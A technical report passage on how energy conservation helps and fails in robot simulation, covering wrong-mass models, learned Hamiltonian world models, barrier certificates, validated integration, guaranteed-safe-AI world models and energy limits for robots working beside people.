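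A wrong mass can also go unnoticed because training succeeds anyway. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael trained swing-up controllers in the correct simulator, where each step subtracts one point until the arm reaches its goal. They added a bonus for bringing the arm's energy closer to its upright value, and in some runs they computed both energies from a model with the wrong mass. The average return during training was −147.8 without the bonus. With the bonus, it rose to about −90, both with the correct mass and with mass errors of up to 100 percent. With a 300 percent error, the return was still better than without the bonus.

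This is weaker evidence of robustness than it may seem, because the agent never practised with the faulty dynamics. The bonus also can't change which behaviour is best. At each step it equals the increase in a quantity Φ, which is minus the distance from the target energy, apart from a discount on later values. The bonuses along a path nearly cancel except for the terms from its start and end, so an agent can't collect more reward by going round in circles. A false energy could therefore slow or speed up the search without changing its goal. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael conclude that training is a poor way to detect such errors, and that they may harm a controller's performance later, on hardware with the correct mass.

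### Comparing with a reference

Running a controller in a second simulator can reveal that it depends on the first. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, trained controllers to balance a pole on a cart. With one training method, controllers trained in PyBullet scored an average of 152.75 there and 2.39 in MuJoCo. Those trained in MuJoCo scored 199.49 there and 130.22 in PyBullet. The test doesn't show whether differences in parameters, integrators or contact models caused the drops in score.

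An energy formula gives a more specific test when applied to motion from a different source. For the real arm's straight fall, the formula with m₂ = 1.3 gives 2.94 joules less at the bottom than at the top, although the arm has lost no energy. The formula with the correct mass gives the same value throughout.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael use this idea to test simulators. They start from a reference set of invariants, relations that a correct simulation must satisfy. For the Acrobot, these are that its energy stays constant in free motion and that cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 for each joint angle θ. They check every invariant on motion from the simulator under test and infer where the fault lies from the ones that fail.

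They tried this on 15 faults they had put into their own versions of the Acrobot and Reacher, a two-link arm that reaches for targets. Seven were wrong constants, two were errors in the forces, two were numerical (explicit Euler and a coarse time step), and four were errors in the reported observations. With noise-free data, the method located all 15 and raised no alarm on two correct simulators. A second stage recovered the invariant from the faulty motion and tested which single constant could explain it. It identified the right constant in all seven cases, with an error of at most about two parts in ten million. For explicit Euler, it found no constant that fitted. The method can therefore distinguish a wrong mass from energy added by an integrator, which isn't possible from a rise in energy error alone.

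The method gets worse quickly with noise. With noise of 0.001 in the observations, it located 12 of the 15 faults but identified only two of the seven constants. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael recommend the second stage for comparing simulators, not for data logged from hardware. They also ran an ordinary statistical test on the same invariant errors, and it located 14 faults. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having a correct reference, and for a real robot someone has to measure the machine to get one.

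One kind of error also does not show up in free motion. If every mass and moment of inertia in the model is half its true value, the arm's weight and its resistance to acceleration halve together, and it swings exactly as before. But the motor now seems twice as strong, which an optimizer would exploit. Detecting this error requires running the real motor, calculating its work from a measured torque, and comparing the result with the change in energy that the model's formula gives.

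### Drift that hides a wrong mass

Gymnasium's Acrobot uses fourth-order Runge–Kutta with a time step of 0.2 seconds. With this time step, the correct simulator's energy drift is large enough to mask a wrong mass.

| Time step | Energy drift with correct masses, relative | Smallest error in m₂ located |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 s (as distributed) | 0.36% | none, even at 30% |
| 0.05 s | 0.0004% | 0.1% or less |
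| 0.01 s | 0.0000015% | 0.1% or less |

An energy-conserving integrator should remove this obstacle, because the correct simulator's energy would stay constant even with a 0.2-second step, so any variation would suggest wrong parameters. A symplectic integrator might not, because its energy oscillation, though bounded, could also hide the error at such a coarse step. No integrator can correct a wrong mass, but a suitable one can make the mass easier to check.

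Comparing two simulations with the same starting state and motor commands does reveal a wrong mass at the 0.2-second step, but it doesn't identify the cause. In a chaotic system, it can also raise a false alarm. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael compared 350 pairs of simulator releases and found no sign that the physics had changed in any of them. Yet in 13 pairs simulating a double pendulum on a cart, the motions were visibly different by the end. After the first step they had differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error, but the gap grew tenfold about every 32 steps in the fastest-growing pair. The researchers therefore judge each pair by its first step.

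### Exact invariants and prediction

Many agents practise in a world model that a neural network has learned from data, so the network must also infer the masses from that data. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tested whether making such a network respect the invariants also makes it more accurate. They trained 84 networks to predict the Acrobot's motion, most of them with a penalty for violating exact invariants, and counted the steps before each network's prediction diverged from the true motion.

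Without the penalty, the average was 45.9 steps. No penalty weight improved that average by more than chance, and the largest weight shortened it by almost 37 steps. One-step prediction error was a better guide to long-run accuracy than the invariants were. The experiment used plain networks and encouraged conservation through a penalty, so it didn't test whether building conservation into a network's structure works better.

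### Networks with an energy built in

A plain network takes in a state and an action and returns the next state directly. A Hamiltonian network returns a single number, the learned energy Ĥ, and the program computes the motion from the slopes of Ĥ, using the Hamiltonian rules given at the start of this report. A Lagrangian network usually learns the mass matrix (the arm's inertia in each posture) and the potential energy, from which the program computes the accelerations under a given motor torque. Without outside forces, Hamiltonian and Lagrangian networks both conserve the energy they have learned, apart from integration error, but that energy may be wrong, as it is for the Acrobot with the wrong mass.

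This structure does rule out one exploit. Suppose a network learns the force on a body moving in a plane, and its error at the point (x, y) is a small swirling force ε(−y, x). A body that goes once round a circle of radius r gains 2πεr² of energy from the error. With ε = 0.1 newtons per metre and r = 1 metre, that is 0.63 joules per lap, and the agent can repeat the lap indefinitely. No potential energy function can produce a swirling force, so a network that derives its forces from one can't have this error. It can still learn a potential with a valley that the real one lacks. A body that enters the valley speeds up and can strike something there, but it loses the energy it gained as it climbs out.

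Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, tested how well these networks conserve the true energy. They found that the energy error depended on how accurate a network's predictions were, not on whether it was Hamiltonian, and that it grew steadily with time in both Hamiltonian and plain networks. They explain that training data constrains only the slopes of Ĥ, and small slope errors can add up to a large energy error. If the slope error stays below δ throughout a region of width D, the energy error can't exceed δD, however long the run. A plain network has no such bound. But the bound may be large, and it applies only where the network is accurate, while an optimizer can search elsewhere.

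Most of the Hamiltonian networks' advantage came from treating velocity as the rate of change of position and learning only how forces change the velocity. Gruver and colleagues gave plain networks the same arrangement, and these nearly matched the Hamiltonian ones on many systems. A penalty that made a plain network symplectic brought no consistent improvement. On MuJoCo's simulated robots, which have motors and contacts, the Hamiltonian networks predicted worse than plain ones in every case. None of these tests involved a planner, and the recorded motions they used would rarely include the kind of lap that an optimizer would seek out, so the tests can't show whether the structure prevents exploits.

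### Agents that practise in learned models

*Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the 2022 paper that compared energy changes with the work done by the actuators, trained agents inside its networks. Its seven simulated machines had no friction or contacts. On the Acrobot, the Lagrangian network's prediction error was about 17 times smaller than the plain network's, and only the agent trained with the Lagrangian network solved the task. On a single pendulum, which isn't sensitive to small errors, the two agents did equally well. The paper attributes the difference to accuracy and doesn't report whether the agent trained with the plain network exploited false energy.

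Three papers from 2026 take the approach further. Das, Kumar and colleagues, in *Integrating Lagrangian Neural Networks into the Dyna Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a mixture of real and predicted experience. *HaM-World* blends a Hamiltonian update with a plain network's output, and a planner uses the resulting model to search for actions. Chen, Zhan and colleagues, in *Structured Latent Dynamics for Long-Horizon Embodied World Models*, added a Hamiltonian module with learned damping to models that predict video of robots at work.

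| Work | Structure | Integrator | Result with the structure | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Lagrangian | second-order Runge–Kutta | Acrobot return 911.8 | 764.5 with a plain network |
| Das and colleagues | Lagrangian | second-order Runge–Kutta | pendulum target reached in about 30,000 steps | 36,500 with a constrained plain network |
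| *HaM-World* | part Hamiltonian | explicit Euler | running-robot return 184.4 | 169.8 without the structure |
| Chen and colleagues | Hamiltonian with damping | semi-implicit Euler | 2.7% more success on household tasks, relative | same model without the module |

None of these integrators conserves the learned energy exactly, and none is fully symplectic. Even Chen and colleagues' semi-implicit Euler is not, because it computes speed-dependent forces from the old momentum. An agent could in principle exploit the integration errors even if the network had learned the physics perfectly.

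Strict conservation can also make a model worse. In *HaM-World*, removing the plain network's contribution and keeping the Hamiltonian part and the motor input reduced the running robot's return to 158.6, below the 169.8 it reached with no energy structure. Real tasks involve friction and contact, which a conserved energy can't represent. *Physically Native World Models* (2026), a position paper, likewise argues that such models shouldn't assume perfect conservation. But adding an unrestricted correction can bring back the exploit that the structure had prevented, because the correction can contain a swirling force.

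*HaM-World* also tests the effect of a wrong mass by training its agent to spin an object with the normal mass, then running it in a simulator where the mass is 50 percent larger. The agent's return fell from 254.0 to 211.2, a loss of 17 percent. The return of TD-MPC2, a leading method without the energy structure, fell from 232.2 to 196.3, a loss of 15 percent. The structured model still scored higher but was no less sensitive to the wrong mass.

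All four works report better task results, as expected if agents exploited their models less. Better prediction alone would also improve results, and none of the four separates the two explanations. The closest evidence comes from *HaM-World*, where planning more than about 6 to 14 steps ahead lowered the actual return on three of four tasks. The planner may have been exploiting errors that build up in longer predictions, or the longer search may have been harder.

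A direct measurement would compare the score the model predicts for a plan with the score the plan gets when it is run, both for plans the search chose and for plans picked at random. An inaccurate model gives errors in both groups. If the predictions are too high mainly for the chosen plans, the search is selecting for the model's mistakes, and the next test would be whether a built-in energy reduces the gap between the two groups.

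## A ball behind an energy barrier: what an energy bound proves inside a simulation

The Acrobot with the wrong mass conserved an incorrect energy. But if a model's masses and forces are correct, conservation of energy can prove that a body never reaches certain places, whatever an optimizer does.

A ball of mass 1 moves in a double well with potential energy V(q) = (q² − 1)²/4. The valleys are at q = −1 and q = 1, and the hump between them, at q = 0, has a height of 0.25. The ball starts in the right-hand valley with a total energy of 0.15. Kinetic energy can't be negative, so a ball at q = 0 must have a total energy of at least 0.25. The ball would have to pass through q = 0 to reach the left-hand valley, so it never gets there.

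### The argument as a certificate

A certificate is a mathematical object that proves that every motion in a stated set is safe. *BarrierBench* (2025), a set of test problems for language models that search for such proofs, uses a common kind called a barrier certificate. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that is zero or negative at every permitted starting state and positive at every unsafe state. If B never increases along any motion, no motion can get from a permitted starting state to an unsafe one.

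For the ball, B = E − 0.15 is a barrier certificate, where E is the total energy. B is at most zero at the start, at least 0.1 on the hump, and constant as the ball moves. The proof covers every starting state in the right-hand valley with energy up to 0.15 and doesn't require computing any paths. *Review on Set-Theoretic Methods for Safety Verification and Control of Power System* (2020) gives this as a general advantage of barrier certificates.

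Now add a motor with a power of at most 0.001. The certificate has to change with time:

B = E − 0.15 − 0.001t.

The motor can't increase B, and on the hump B is at least 0.1 − 0.001t, which is positive until t = 100. Therefore, no sequence of motor commands can get the ball across before then. If the simulated energy can be wrong by up to δ, the proof holds for only 1,000(0.1 − δ) time units, or 90 if δ is 0.01.

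The same inequality limits the ball's speed and position.

| Time | Energy at most | Speed at most | Position between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.47 and 1.33 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.32 and 1.38 |
| 90 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.14 and 1.41 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0 and 1.41 |

Many real motors have a limit on force instead of power. Since the speed is at most √(2E), a force of at most F can raise √E by at most F/√2 per unit of time. With F = 0.001, the proof holds for 159 time units.

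The ball may still be safe after the energy bound can no longer prove it. For example, a motor that brakes as often as it pushes might never bring the ball near the hump. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Finite-time Safety Verification of Continuous-time Perturbed Deterministic Systems* (2024) proves that a time-dependent certificate exists whenever a system is safe over a finite period, provided that the starting states form a closed, bounded set and the safe region is open and bounded. But that certificate need not involve energy and may be hard to find.

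### What the energy leaves open

The ball has enough energy from the start to reach a glass at q = 1.2, so the bound can't show whether or when the ball will hit it. A glass at q = 1.35, where the potential energy is 0.169, is safe for the first 19 time units. If the ball hits something inside its region, the certificate remains valid only if the collision adds no energy, and some contact models add energy.

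The bound is also weaker for machines with many parts. Ten joules can lift a 10-kilogram robot by about 10 centimetres, or move it at 1.4 metres per second. But if all of that energy went into a 100-gram fingertip, it would move at 14 metres per second. An energy bound alone can't rule this out, even if the robot's joints make it impossible.

### Constants that exist and constants one can compute

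The argument so far uses only the exact equations. To apply it to a simulated ball, we need to know the error band δ.

For Störmer–Verlet, the leading difference between the modified energy and the true one is

h² (p²V″/12 − V′²/24),

where V′ and V″ are the slope and curvature of the potential. Over all states with an energy up to 0.25, this varies by about 0.19h², so a step of 0.1 gives a band of about 0.002. Without a motor, that would leave the ball far below the hump. But 0.002 is an estimate from the leading term alone, and a proof also has to bound the remainder.

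Theorems about symplectic methods bound the remainder, but often with constants that nobody has computed. *The existence of explicit symplectic integrators for general nonseparable Hamiltonian systems* (2025) proves a typical result, which holds for all steps below some positive h₀ but doesn't give the value of h₀, so a user can't tell whether a step of 0.1 is short enough. *Numerical invariant tori of symplectic integrators for integrable Hamiltonian systems* (2018) gives a bound of c·hˢ that holds for all time, where s is the order of the method, but c is also unspecified. This bound holds only for starting states in a Cantor set, which has so many gaps that a tiny rounding error could move the ball out of it.

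Applying the long-time theorem to the ball also risks circular reasoning. The theorem requires the numerical solution to stay in a fixed bounded set (*Dynamics, numerical analysis, and some geometry*, 2017), which is part of what we want to prove about the ball.

We can avoid this circularity by using actual numbers. We can draw a box slightly larger than the region that the energy bound allows. While the ball is in the box, the theorem limits its energy, and that limit keeps it in the smaller region. If a single step is too short to take the ball from the smaller region out of the box, the ball never leaves the box. This argument needs a numerical value for the energy band and a limit on how far the ball can move in one step, so knowing only that such constants exist isn't enough. The argument fails for two point masses attracted by gravity, because the same total energy allows any speed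 if they come close enough together.

Even a complete theorem would not cover rounding error. *Backward error analysis for matrix discretizations of 2-D Euler equations* (2026), which proves such bounds for a model of fluid flow, notes that over exponentially long times rounding drift will outweigh the error the theorem controls. If the ball has a motor, a fixed band isn't justified, because a controller may be able to extract energy from the integrator, as it did with the switchable spring.

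### A balance sheet for each step

Energy-conserving methods avoid the unknown constants. With a discrete-gradient method, the energy changes in each step by exactly the motor's work, so if the simulator limits that work to 0.001h per step, the simulated energy obeys the same bound as the true energy. The only remaining energy error comes from solver tolerance and rounding, which a program can measure as it runs.

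*Basin-Preserving Discretizations of Modern Hopfield Retrieval Dynamics* (2026) gives an idea of the size of these errors. It simulates a model of memory in which the state slides down an energy landscape into one of several valleys. The discrete-gradient method satisfied its energy identity to within 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step. At that rate, 10,000 steps of 0.01 would add about 10⁻¹⁰ to the ball's energy and shorten the 100 time units covered by the proof by less than a millionth of a unit.

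However, the method required a lot of computation. A simple solver failed at large steps, and a general-purpose one needed 200 to 300 evaluations per step, although according to the paper, a tailored solver should need far fewer. A competing method needed only one evaluation per step, but its exact law applied to a modified energy, and at large steps the true energy could deviate greatly from that law.

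A simulation can also balance energy exactly and still get the timing wrong. *On the exact discretization of the classical harmonic oscillator equation* (2009) proves that a discrete-gradient method still conserves energy exactly if one replaces the step h in its formulas by any positive number. Replacing h by h/2 would make the ball move at half speed, and every energy check would still pass. According to *Locally exact modifications of numerical integrators* (2011), replacing h by (2/w)tan(wh/2) instead, where w is the local frequency, makes small oscillations run exactly on time.

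### Hopping over the hump

The proof for the real ball relied on the ball moving continuously and therefore passing through q = 0 on its way to the other valley. A simulated ball exists only at separate time points. Suppose it is at q = −1 with a velocity of 0.5, so its energy is 0.125, half the height of the hump. A discrete-gradient step of h = 4 can put it at q = 1, in the other valley, with the same velocity and energy.

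The equations for this step have three solutions, at q = −0.71, 0.71 and 1. Two of them are on the wrong side of the hump, but all three have an energy of exactly 0.125, so an energy check can't distinguish them. Which one the simulation uses depends on where the solver starts its search.

A limit on the step rules this out. Suppose the ball hops from −a to b, with a and b positive and an energy below 0.25 at both ends. The square of its velocity at −a is then less than a² − a⁴/2, so its speed there is less than a, and likewise its speed at b is less than b. The method moves the ball by h times the average of the two velocities, so

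a + b < ½h (a + b).

This requires a step h greater than 2, so with any step up to 2, the ball stays on its side of the barrier while its energy is below 0.25, even with a motor.

For other systems, a cruder check is to compare the farthest the body can move in one time step, h times the speed limit, with the narrowest gap it would have to jump. At an energy of 0.15 and a time step of 0.1, the ball moves at most 0.055 per step, while the gap between the two permitted regions is 0.95 wide. A thin wall would require a much shorter time step.

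Certificates for discrete-time models can have the same gap. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) defines a system as safe if its state is outside the unsafe set at every time step. If the unsafe set is a narrow strip around the hump, a ball that jumps over the strip between two time steps counts as safe. Proving that nothing crosses requires either adding the entire far side to the unsafe set or checking the motion between steps.

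### Enclosing the true motion

Validated integration does check between the steps. It computes regions guaranteed to contain the true solution of the equations, rather than one approximate path. It uses interval arithmetic, in which every number is a range, so that [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7]. The program rounds lower ends down and upper ends up so that rounding never excludes the true value.

Suppose the ball is at q = 1 with velocity 0.5, and the step is 0.1. The program first guesses a box that should contain the ball for the whole step, say with q from 0.99 to 1.06 and velocity from 0.47 to 0.52. In this box, the force is between −0.14 and 0.02. Within these bounds, the position can rise by at most 0.052 during the step, and the velocity can fall by at most 0.014 or rise by at most 0.002. These changes would leave the ball inside the box, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that its exact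 trajectory stays there throughout the step.

*On a New Algorithm for the Computation of Enclosures* describes this test as part of Lohner's widely used algorithm. The algorithm then uses a Taylor series to compute a much narrower range for the state at the end of the step, and uses the box to bound the terms left out of the series.

The ranges tend to grow from step to step, and part of this growth, known as the wrapping effect, is artificial. *Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* (2016) illustrates the effect with a frictionless spring of frequency 1. The true motion rotates a square of possible states without enlarging it, but the program encloses the tilted square in an upright box, which has to be larger. With a step of 0.1, repeated wrapping makes the box about 300 times as wide after one oscillation. Shorter steps make the box grow even more, because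 the program wraps the square more often.

Lohner's remedy is to rotate the box with the motion. Another is to enclose the states in a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus a small remainder. *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025) explains that Taylor models avoid most of the wrapping effect, and mentions their use in solar-system dynamics and particle-beam physics.

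Chaos makes the enclosure grow whichever box is chosen. *Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis* (2016) applied a validated integrator to the Lorenz model of convection in double precision, and the enclosure blew up after 25 time units. An ordinary integrator would have continued without warning.

A validated integration step also takes much more computation than an ordinary one. A robot with 18 joint motions has 18 positions and 18 velocities, so a box that turns with the motion needs a 36-by-36 matrix, and the program has to update its 1,296 numbers at every step. The Taylor series requires smooth forces, so each hard contact needs separate treatment.

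For a known plan, an enclosure can determine whether and when the ball hits the glass at q = 1.2, which an energy bound can't do. If the motor may do anything within its limits, the enclosure has to cover every possible command and soon becomes wide, while the energy bound already allows for all of them.

### A planner that checks its energy

A contact-implicit planner chooses when and where a robot touches things, together with the rest of its motion. *Global Convergence of an SQP Method for Contact-Implicit Trajectory Optimization* (Pan, Wang and Zhu, 2025) proves that one such planner always finishes and that the plan it returns has bounded energy at every time point.

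The method treats contact as an energy barrier. When the gap x between two bodies falls below a small distance d, the planner adds a potential energy of (x − d)⁴/x⁵, which becomes infinite as the gap closes. A finite energy therefore keeps the bodies apart, as it keeps the ball off the hump. Joints have similar barriers, and friction only removes energy.

The planner uses backward Euler steps, which lose energy in a valley but can gain it on a hump. For a mass of 1 without a motor, one step changes the energy by

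−½(v′ − v)² − ½V″h²v′²,

with the curvature V″ taken somewhere between the old and new positions. On a hump V″ is negative, so the second term adds energy. If h is less than 1/L, where L is the largest curvature in size, the gain is less than h times the new kinetic energy. The energy can then grow at most exponentially.

Pan and colleagues derive a bound of this kind for robots with motors and gravity:

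E′ ≤ e^(6h/m) [E + ½h((G + F)² + r²)].

Here E is the kinetic energy plus the potential energy of springs and barriers, G is the size of the gravitational force, F is the largest control force, and r is the error the solver leaves in the equations. The smallest eigenvalue of the mass matrix, m, is the robot's effective mass in its lightest direction.

The proof requires h to be below both 1/L and m/6. The robot must also start with its joints intact and without touching anything, because the barrier energy would otherwise be infinite. To keep L finite, the planner caps the barrier energy. Pan and colleagues avoid a circular argument by first deriving an energy bound that doesn't depend on the cap, then setting the cap above that bound.

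After each round of optimization, the planner checks the inequality at each time point in order. At the first failure, it halves the step by inserting a new time point and optimizes again. Pan and colleagues prove that this loop ends after finitely many halvings. They also prove that the resulting plan satisfies the bound at every time point and that no small change would improve it much. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and does not cover the motion between time points.

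The planner was tested on a two-legged robot, a four-legged robot, a pushing task and a two-fingered gripper that turned a cube. Each two-second plan took 6 minutes to 2 hours to compute. The energy check never failed, so the tests don't show how well the halving works.

The bound is too loose to prevent most exploits. If m is 1, the exponential factor alone reaches about 160,000 over two seconds, so a plan could gain many times its initial energy from integration error and still satisfy the bound. Pan and colleagues needed the bound to make their solver converge, which only requires it to be finite. The same loop could enforce a tighter limit by comparing the energy change in each time step with the work done by the motors and gravity, and halving the time step whenever the excess is above a set threshold.

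## Proving safety against a world model: what conservation contributes

The energy certificate for the ball covers every motion its equations allow. It applies to a real ball only if the real mass, forces and motor match those equations. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes safety proofs for AI systems in general, including household robots and self-driving cars. The hardest part of the proof is then showing that the model matches the world.

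### A model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't give such a guarantee, because testers may miss a failure that an adversary later finds.

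For a robot arm working beside a person, the specification could limit the energy of any contact, and the proof could use a barrier certificate. The world model would need equations for the arm and some description of the person. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should allow a set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting one, and that the verifier should check the specification against all of them.

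They also rank kinds of world model by how much safety each would give. A trained black-box simulator ranks near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models formally proven to follow from the fundamental laws of physics rank higher still. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) similarly distinguishes traditional simulators, which can check physical invariants at each step, from learned world models, which generally offer evidence of plausibility rather than proof. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes a system whose models are readable programs with declared laws that software can verify, and conservation of energy is an obvious law to include.

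### What soundness requires

Suppose a real system and its model start in matching states and run for one step. The model is sound if it allows an outcome that matches whatever the real system does. Applying this at every step shows that each real path has a counterpart in the model, so if no path in the model reaches an unsafe state, no real path does either. A sound model may also allow behaviours that never occur in reality, which can prevent a proof of safety from succeeding but don't invalidate one that does.

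Control engineers use a version of this condition called reachset conformance. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines it in terms of reachable sets. For every permitted starting state and sequence of inputs, everything the real system can reach at step k must lie within what the model can reach:

R_real(k) ⊆ R_model(k).

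If the model's set doesn't overlap the unsafe set, the real system's set can't overlap it either.

Suppose an arm moves at up to 1 metre per second and the model gives its mass as 10 kilograms. A verifier can prove that the modelled arm's kinetic energy is at most ½ × 10 × 1² = 5 joules. If the real mass is 30 percent higher, the real arm can have 6.5 joules, so the certificate is false for the real arm even though it is correct for the model. As with the Acrobot, conserving energy exactly doesn't reveal that the model's mass is wrong.

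A model that allows any mass from 9 to 14 kilograms includes the real arm. But it also allows energies as high as 7 joules at 1 metre per second, so the verifier can't prove a 5-joule limit unless the arm slows to about 0.85 metres per second.

### What conservation removes and what it cannot add

A plan can depend on energy that the integrator adds, as the double pendulum's swing-up plan did under Euler's method. An integrator that loses energy can also make a proof false. For example, a simulated pendulum that loses energy may never swing back up to a person's hand, even though the real pendulum does.

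An energy-conserving integrator removes both errors, so the verifier needs little or no allowance for false energy. A symplectic integrator may also need only a small allowance. For the spring simulated with Störmer–Verlet at wh = 0.1, the energy error was at most 0.25 percent, or 0.0125 joules out of 5. The wrong mass causes an error of 1.5 joules, which is 120 times as large.

Conservation narrows the set of behaviours a model allows, but an unsound model needs a wider set because it already excludes behaviours the real system can produce. Suppose the arm contains a balancing spring that the programmer left out, and the spring can release 2 joules. The real arm can then reach 7 joules instead of 5. The model excludes this motion because it has no source for the extra energy. A cruder model that let the energy vary by 3 joules would have included it.

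Leaving out friction is usually harmless when the proof sets an upper limit on energy, because friction removes energy unless the surface is moving, like a conveyor belt. But some safety devices need energy to work. Suppose a spring-loaded guard stores 5 joules and needs 4 to latch. In a frictionless model, the guard provably latches, but if friction removes 2 joules, only 3 remain and the real guard stays open. Wear can also make a sound model unsound, for instance when an old brake absorbs less energy per stop than it did when new.

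Contact rules can exclude real behaviour too. Dojo's contacts never bounce, so a proof based on Dojo wouldn't cover a tool that bounces off a table towards someone.

### Where energy is the safety limit

Conservation contributes most when the harm depends directly on energy, as it does when a robot hits a person. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, sets limits on speed, force, pressure and energy transfer for each part of the body. Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau (2026), in *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, give its rule for converting a force limit into an energy limit. The rule treats the body part as a spring of stiffness k. Compressing it by a distance x takes a force of kx and stores ½kx² of energy, so if f is the largest permissible force, the limit is

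E_max = f²/(2k).

Suppose f is 150 newtons and k is 25,000 newtons per metre. The limit is 0.45 joules. If the body part can't move away and has to absorb all the arm's energy, a 10-kilogram arm can safely move at up to 0.3 metres per second. A 13-kilogram arm at the same speed has 0.585 joules and presses with about 171 newtons.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated the content of ISO/TS 15066, as The Robot Report explains. It covers power and force limiting, a method that permits contact between robot and person. According to IBF Solutions, this method has become much more important in recent years, and robots that use it usually work without safety fences.

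A limit on kinetic energy alone doesn't protect a person whom the robot has pinned against a wall, because the virtual springs of a position controller keep pressing even when nothing moves. Saqib and colleagues point out that stopping the robot may leave the person trapped, so they limit the sum of the kinetic energy and the energy of the virtual springs.

### Measuring energy while the robot runs

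A controller that stiffens a stretched virtual spring adds energy to the robot, as the controller of the switchable spring did. An energy tank limits how much it can add. The tank is a number in the controller's memory that rises when damping removes energy from the robot and falls when a change in stiffness adds some. When the tank is empty, the controller may not add any more.

Let H be the robot's energy, including its virtual springs, and T the amount in the tank. If damping has removed d, stiffness changes have added w and people or objects outside have added e, then

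H = H₀ − d + w + e
T = T₀ + d − w,

where H₀ and T₀ are the starting values. Adding the two lines gives H + T = H₀ + T₀ + e. Since T can't be negative, H is never more than H₀ + T₀ + e. The controller can therefore switch stiffness as often and as cleverly as it likes without gaining energy beyond that limit.

A controller can also add up all the work its motors do. If a motor holds its torque constant between two readings of the joint angle, its work is exactly the torque times the change in angle. This calculation doesn't involve the arm's mass. If the arm starts at rest, moves horizontally and has received at most 5 joules of work, it has at most 5 joules of kinetic energy, whether its mass is 10 kilograms or 13. With the full 5 joules, the heavier arm moves at 0.88 metres per second instead of 1.

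This is the strongest use of conservation in a safety argument, because it relies on the real arm conserving energy rather than on a simulation doing so. It still assumes that the torque reading is right and that the arm has no other source of energy. The mass also still matters because of gravity. If the arm drops by 10 centimetres, the unmodelled 3 kilograms release about 2.9 joules that the energy account would miss.

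*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) uses an energy tank to enforce the specification's energy limits directly, because the standard procedure often restricts robots' motion more than necessary. The paper validates the method only in simulation. An energy-conserving integrator is useful for such a test because false energy from the integrator would look like an error in the tank's energy accounting.

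Califano, Logmans and Roozing (2024), in *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions*, tested a simpler method on a real arm. A filter between the controller and the motors enforces the condition

power flowing in ≤ γ(K_max − K),

where K is the kinetic energy, K_max is its limit and γ determines how early the filter intervenes. If the controller's torques would break the condition, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies it. As K approaches K_max, the permitted power falls to zero. Califano and colleagues prove that the filter's corrections only ever remove energy, whatever controller it is attached to. An optimizer could therefore train the controller without having to be trusted to respect the limit.

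The filter doesn't account for a person pushing the arm. If the push supplies power P and the motion settles, the kinetic energy exceeds the limit by P/γ. With a 2-watt push and a γ of 10 per second, the excess is 0.2 joules. A larger γ reduces the excess but makes the filter intervene later and less smoothly.

The experiments used a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint arm that received torque commands 1,000 times a second. They included a sudden loss of contact and a person pushing the arm. Califano and colleagues report that the filter worked robustly despite sensor errors, delays and imperfect torques. But the filter calculates K from inertia values that the robot's software supplies. If the software's value for the mass is 10 kilograms and the true mass is 13, a 5-joule limit allows 6.5 joules. Entering the highest plausible mass fixes this, but reduces the arm's speed by about 12 percent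 if that mass is 13 kilograms.

Saqib and colleagues instead adjust the controller's stiffness and damping. They scale the stiffness by a factor

r = 1/(1 + (E/β)^α),

where E is the robot's energy, β is a threshold below the limit and α sets how sharply the change occurs. With α = 10, r is 0.999 when E is half of β, and 0.5 when E equals β. Near the limit, a second term takes over and keeps the energy of all the virtual springs together below half the limit, however far the joints are from their targets. If someone pushes the robot so hard that it moves fast, the controller adds damping. In tests on TALOS, a humanoid robot, in simulation and on hardware, the controller limited energy as expected. It also needs the robot's masses to compute its kinetic energy.

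### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that such proofs will extend far beyond software. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a popular software-testing library argues that a proof relative to a world model still requires someone to show that the model matches reality, and that this time might be better spent analysing the threats directly. He adds that even small AI models are far too large for current verification tools. He also criticizes a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products harmless to humans, arguing that biologists know too little to write the model.

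Existing successes support part of this criticism. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers exhaustively checked the logic of a computer that helped it navigate, but their proof didn't cover the parachute or the weather. HACMS, a US defence research programme, put formally verified software into a manned helicopter. The software withstood sustained hacking attempts, but that result doesn't cover the helicopter's flight.

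One of several replies from Dalrymple and colleagues is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee weakens quickly over a long run. At 1,000 steps per second, an hour has 3.6 million steps, and an ε of one in a million lowers the guaranteed probability to less than 3 percent. A 99 percent guarantee requires an ε below about three in a billion.

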